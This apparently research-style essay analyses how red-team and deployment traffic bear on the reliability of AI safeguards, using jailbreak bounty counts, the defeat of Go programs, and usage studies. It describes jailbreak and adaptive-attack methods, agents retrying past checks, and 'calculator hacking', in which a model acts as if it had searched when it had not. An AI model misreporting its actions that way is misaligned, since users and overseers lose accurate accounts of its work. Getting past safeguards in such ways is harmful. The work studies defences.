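| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
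| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | none in the reward programme |

The number of queries per vulnerability doubled after the first redesign and stayed the same after the second. This does not settle which kind of adversary the testers resemble. Two vulnerabilities are too few for a reliable rate. If the first two systems had been equally easy to break, the combined filter would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The second redesign aimed mainly to reduce computing costs, so there was no reason to expect another doubling. The systems also protected different models, and the rewards and questions changed for the third test.

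A final version adds a detector that reads the model's internal activity. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that produced answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Cunningham and colleagues report that this version had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities of the systems they tested and flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

A count of vulnerabilities does not measure how useful each one is to an attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 32% and 49% under two kinds of attack. Cunningham and colleagues are not very reassured by these drops, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that other attacks could weaken the model's abilities less.

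Government testers have seen a similar increase in the effort needed to jailbreak models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of testing up to late 2025. For biological misuse, the expert time needed to find a jailbreak rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models. Yet the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says protection still varies between companies.

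A factor of 40 is a little over five doublings. But comparing two models does not show how many patches separate them, or whether the required effort rose steadily or jumped after a single redesign. The increase is also consistent with either kind of tester. An expert who adapts to the safeguards but has limited time will take longer as the safeguards improve, and so will a sampler.

### The case for each reading

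Those who think red teams resemble smoothed adversaries can point to the rising effort in both sets of safeguard tests. They can add that testers share habits and ideas, so a patch for a common idea also stops many people who have not yet tried it. The results within attack families support this, since one example and its imitations blocked most attacks of the same kind. On this view, the Go attackers are a special case because they could play any number of games against a program that never changed.

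The evidence against treating red teams as smoothed adversaries comes from changes in the search method. KataGo's patches held against old attackers but failed against newly trained ones, which did not clearly take more effort to produce. Fuzzing is the closest of these methods to pure sampling, yet practitioners still expect a better tool to find bugs that more machines would not. The institute has defeated every language model system it tested, which suggests that expert testers can still find the remaining failures, although they need longer.

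The second case is stronger for optimising searchers. In Go, the attackers passed neither part of the discovery-time test for a smoothed source. The effort needed to find new failures did not clearly grow, and patches failed once the search resumed. The question remains open for crowds of people, because the safeguard figures compare different systems, while the test needs a long series of patches to one system, with the same testers and the same measure of effort. Crowds may well pass it, but only relative to the ideas circulating among them, which change when someone publishes a new attack.

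### When a red team finds nothing

If a tester draws n independent inputs from a fixed source and finds no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate on that source is at most about 3/n. The definition of smoothness then extends this limit to other sources. If another source is σ-smooth relative to the tester's, its error rate is at most

3/(nσ).

After a million clean draws, the limit is three errors per million for the tester's own source and three per 10,000 for a source with σ = 0.01. For σ = 10^-6 the formula gives 3, which rules nothing out because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The calculation also assumes the model has not changed since the test, so a developer has to repeat the test after each patch.

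Results for the two-stage filter differed depending on who tested it. Testers in the reward programme sent 569,000 queries without finding an attack that worked on all eight questions. If we treat the queries as independent draws, which is generous, this group found such attacks at a rate below about one in 190,000 queries. But Cunningham and colleagues report that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

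An optimising searcher that finds nothing gives a different kind of evidence, because it shows only that this search failed from this starting point and with this budget. Tseng and colleagues trained two separate attackers against the final network from their nine rounds, and at 4,096 search steps per move these attackers won only 4% and 5% of their games. The ninth attacker won 59% at the same setting, though someone who had seen only the other two results might have called the network nearly secure.

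Slow progress also does not show that a successful attack is far away. The original attacker on KataGo improved little for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even when KataGo searched deeply. A red team that stopped just before then would have reported a strong defence.

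## Whether deployment users behave like smoothed adversaries

Unlike a red team, most people who use a released system are not looking for failures. The system's inputs come mainly from ordinary users, people who copy a published attack, attackers who change their methods after each patch, and AI agents, whose actions determine what they encounter next. These sources differ in how widely they spread their inputs, how well past traffic predicts those inputs, and how they respond to a patch.

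### Ordinary users

Ordinary users make a wide range of requests, and the mix changes over time. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations by topic. Over the year to July 2025, writing fell from 36% of messages to 24%, requests for information rose from 14% to 24%, and work with images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7%. Media requests peaked in April 2025, after ChatGPT gained new image features, and then stayed above their earlier level.

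The largest of these increases is a factor of about 3.5. With the 2024 shares as the reference distribution, this gives a σ of about 0.28 for a filter that sees only the topic, so log₂(1/σ) is less than 2 bits. Ordinary users are very smooth by this coarse measure.

Individual prompts can change much more than topics do. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models, across 192 pairings of periods, user groups or places. They measured similarity with MAUVE, a score that is near 1 for samples that look alike and near 0 for samples that barely overlap. The average score was 0.54 between periods and 0.05 between places.

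In the same study, small open models fine-tuned on prompts from one setting and tested in another lost an average of 73% of comparisons with models trained on the test setting. These comparisons measured the quality of answers, not decisions to answer or refuse. MAUVE scores also cannot be converted into values of σ, because MAUVE measures overall overlap, while σ depends on whichever set of inputs has grown most. Still, a developer who launches a product in a new country should not assume that the product's existing traffic is a good reference distribution.

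Traffic also differs between products. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that groups conversations by subject without showing analysts the raw text. Web and mobile app development alone made up more than 10% of a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, whereas all computer programming made up 4.2% of the ChatGPT messages.

Researchers disagree about where the drift comes from. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Individual users' habits hardly changed, but habits across the population changed about three times as much, mainly because new users differed from earlier ones. Chatterji and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the work-related share of ChatGPT messages to changes among existing users. The two studies cover different products and behaviours, so both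 may be right.

Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat contains unusually many heavy users and many automated requests built from identical templates. Seegmiller and Preum's figures may therefore be weak evidence about a typical chatbot's users.

If habits are as persistent as Hicke and Tomlinson found, most ordinary users will probably send much the same prompts after a patch as before it, though none of these studies tested that directly. A new feature is more likely to change what people send, as the image tools did.

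### Past traffic as a reference distribution

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well old conversations predict a new model's failures. The OpenAI researchers took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on the new model's real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

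The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they were more accurate than that assumption on eight of the 11 categories that changed most, those whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They trace most of the large errors to differences between the test environment and the live product. Without those differences, changes in users' prompts would have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error in any category.

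This is good evidence that past traffic can serve as a reference distribution for ordinary chat, at least for failures common enough to measure. But σ-smoothness requires a limit on the probability of every set of inputs, including those an attacker would choose, and the study checked only 20 categories. It also excluded business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a new model can fail on kinds of prompt that its predecessor handled correctly. Replacing the whole model may therefore cause new failures even if the users do not change. In the threshold game, by contrast, the midpoint learner never mislabels an input whose label it has already seen.

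### People who copy an attack

When someone publishes a working jailbreak, many people may send nearly the same prompt. Their inputs are highly concentrated, possibly on a prompt that past traffic never contained. Past traffic becomes a better guide once it includes these copies.

Tamkin and colleagues found a large group of conversations in which many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic concluded that the accounts were acting together and removed them. Abusive traffic can therefore be concentrated on a single prompt structure, though this case doesn't show how many people copy attacks independently. Several abuse campaigns in the study varied their wording enough to evade simple text matching, so a patch that blocks only the exact published text may miss many copies.

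In the theory, copies of an attack are harmless because the learner corrects its rule before the next one arrives. A real developer takes time to respond. If 10,000 people a day send a prompt that works and the patch takes three days, the model makes 30,000 errors, compared with one in the theory. A good patch then stops the errors until someone publishes another attack, so the total number of errors depends on both how fast the developer responds and how well patches generalise.

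### Attackers who adapt to each patch

A determined attacker responds to a patch by looking for inputs it does not cover. Past traffic is a poor reference distribution for this attacker, who has reason to choose the kinds of inputs the developer has rarely seen. These inputs may also be very precise by the time the attacker sends them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one espionage campaign, AI agents monitored whether security products detected the attackers' malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware, with little human work, until it was no longer detected.

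The defences in that case were other companies' security products, not Claude's safeguards. Anthropic writes that persistent attackers continually test its own safeguards too, but it does not report how many attempts they needed before and after each change. Nobody can apply the discovery-time test without those numbers. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable and says they "aren't typical misuse".

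A single developer may see only part of an attacker's search. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. An attacker could refine a prompt on one company's model and send only the finished version to another's. The second company would see one very precise input and none of the failed attempts.

### Agents that choose their own situations

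An AI agent acts in steps, such as opening a file, running a program or sending a request, and the result of each step becomes part of its next input. Even if users' initial requests are well spread out, the agent's choices may lead it mostly into a small set of situations.

If a patched agent is twice as likely as the previous version to take each of 100 particular steps, it is 2^100 times as likely to follow the whole path. If the developer uses complete runs of the old agent as the reference distribution, σ can be as small as 2^-100, even though no single step has become more than twice as likely. An agent that retries until something works is also more likely to find gaps in its restrictions. If a random action gets past a check one time in a million, an agent that tries 1,000 such actions per task gets past it in about one task in a thousand.

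The patch therefore changes where the inputs come from as well as the learner's rule. Smoothness allows the inputs to depend on the learner in this way, as long as they do not become too concentrated. We cannot rule out such concentration from old runs alone, because they contain only situations that the old agent reached.

Williams and colleagues tried to reconstruct such situations from about 120,000 runs of a coding agent used by OpenAI's employees. A language model simulated the agent's tools, because letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test was meant to predict. A second model then had to tell real runs from simulated ones, a task where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time after the simulator received the original run, the matching code, examples of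 past tool results and read-only access to network services.

Realistic simulation makes past agent traffic more useful, but Williams and colleagues point out that the original run helps less when the new model takes a very different path. A new kind of failure is also most likely to matter in those cases.

Anthropic found that in most of the cyber operations in its 2026 report, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack directly, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. Because these agents were following their operators' aims, the cases do not show how often an agent with a harmless task reaches a dangerous situation by itself.

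### When most traffic is smooth

A small share of attackers can determine how errors grow, even if everyone else is smooth. In the earlier example of thresholds on a continuous scale, with a billion messages a day, one message in a million might come from an attacker who can always find the disagreement region, and the rest from a smooth source with σ = 10^-6. The table gives the midpoint learner's expected mistakes in this case.

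| Traffic | After one day | After 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| All smooth | at most 50 | at most 60 |
| One message in a million from an unrestricted attacker | at least 1,000 | at least 1 million |
| Attackers send only 1,000 messages in total | at most 1,050 | at most 1,060 |

Errors from smooth traffic grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, whereas errors from a constant share of attackers grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Mixing the attack with ordinary traffic does little to make the combined traffic smooth. If an attacker's favourite prompt has a reference probability of 2^-120 and makes up a millionth of all traffic, log₂(1/σ) for the combined traffic is still about 100 bits.

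This growth eventually stops because the number of possible inputs is finite. A threshold on one 64-bit score allows at most 64 mistakes. The earlier linear filter, with 1,000 weights, allows about 490,000 mistakes on prompts of up to 30 tokens, and the attacker would need about 490 days to reach that limit at 1,000 mistakes a day.

One can reply that the last row of the table is more realistic than the second, because attackers are few, they have limited time and money, and companies can close their accounts. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If each had sent 1,000 messages, the total would be less than a thousandth of one day's traffic, assuming a billion messages a day. Finding a jailbreak can also take experts much longer than it used to, as the safeguard tests in the last section showed.

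The count of banned accounts includes only the attackers Anthropic caught, and bans do not always keep people out. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned. Tamkin and colleagues found accounts that resold access to Claude without permission. In Anthropic's 2026 report, one criminal group used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Automation also weakens the limit on time, because agents can keep searching while their operators do something else.

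To settle this, a developer would have to measure how many attack attempts reach inputs on which the patched system still errs, and whether that number grows with total traffic. If the number levels off, smooth users determine the long-run growth in errors, but if it stays a constant share of traffic, attackers do. The developer would also need to know how many people are behind the accounts, how often they return after a ban, and how many attempts each new failure takes before and after a patch. It would have to estimate how many successful attacks it missed.

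The large usage studies cannot supply these figures. Chatterji and colleagues excluded banned accounts from their classified messages, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that their method cannot find rare misuse, even when the consequences are serious.

### Rare failures at deployment scale

Ordinary users can cause regular failures simply because there are so many of them. If a model fails on a set of inputs that makes up one in a billion queries, and it receives a billion queries a day, it fails once a day on average. A test of a million random queries has only about a one in 1,000 chance of finding the problem.

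More traffic means more failures, even if the model and what people ask stay the same. Chatterji and colleagues report that ChatGPT's consumer traffic rose from 451 million messages a day in June 2024 to 2,627 million a year later. At one failure per billion messages, the average would have risen from about one failure every two days to more than two a day.

Without patches, one failure a day adds up to 365 in a year. If a patch halves the failure region immediately after each failure, the average wait for the next one doubles each time, and about eight failures occur in the year.

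A developer can sometimes forecast a rare failure before seeing it. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, a prompt that it refuses almost every time may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this chance for each prompt in a small test set, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to estimate the chance for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

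The extrapolation relies on the fact that, if p is the chance of a harmful answer to the worst of n prompts, −ln(−ln p) rises roughly linearly with ln n. Suppose p is one in a million for the worst of 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n then reduces −ln p by a third, so the forecast is about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and one in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

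Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the method underestimated the danger about a third of the time.

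Most of these tests measured how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the chance of a useful answer. The models date from 2024. The largest extrapolation covered a factor of about a thousand, whereas going from a thousand test prompts to a billion queries would require a factor of a million.

The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. Smoothness could relax the first assumption. A source with σ = 0.01 can make the most dangerous prompts at most 100 times as common as in testing, so a developer could allow for this increase by forecasting the worst of 100 times as many prompts. If an attacker searches directly for the worst prompt, σ may be too small for this correction to help.

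### Counting mistakes and limiting harm

All the bounds so far count every mistake equally, however much damage it does. In the earlier threshold filter comparison, the careless learner could make a million mistakes where the midpoint learner made at most 40 on average. But the careless learner's only mistakes are blocking harmless messages. It never lets a harmful one through, because it allows only scores at or below one that has already proved harmless.

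The midpoint learner could make all 40 of its mistakes by allowing harmful messages. If one such message does more damage than 25,000 wrongly blocked ones, the careless learner has the better worst case, even though it can make many more mistakes. A developer who cares about harm would have to weight each kind of error by the harm it does and choose a learner that limits the total.

Even errors of the same kind can differ enormously in the harm they cause. In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, attackers used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A mistake bound would count wrongly allowing a request in that operation the same as wrongly allowing a request for a rude joke.

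If no single error can cause more than a fixed amount of harm, a mistake bound does limit the total, which is at most the number of mistakes times that amount. Without such a ceiling, it gives no limit on harm. Jones and colleagues note that for the most serious risks "even a single failure can be catastrophic". Learning from the first error is then too late, and the important quantity is the probability that any error occurs at all. For n independent queries that each fail with probability p, it is

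1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system receives a billion queries a day and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure on the first day is about 63%. To keep the chance of any failure in a year below 1%, the failure probability per query would have to be below about one in 37 trillion. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 110 trillion random tests without a failure, as many queries as the system receives in 300 years.
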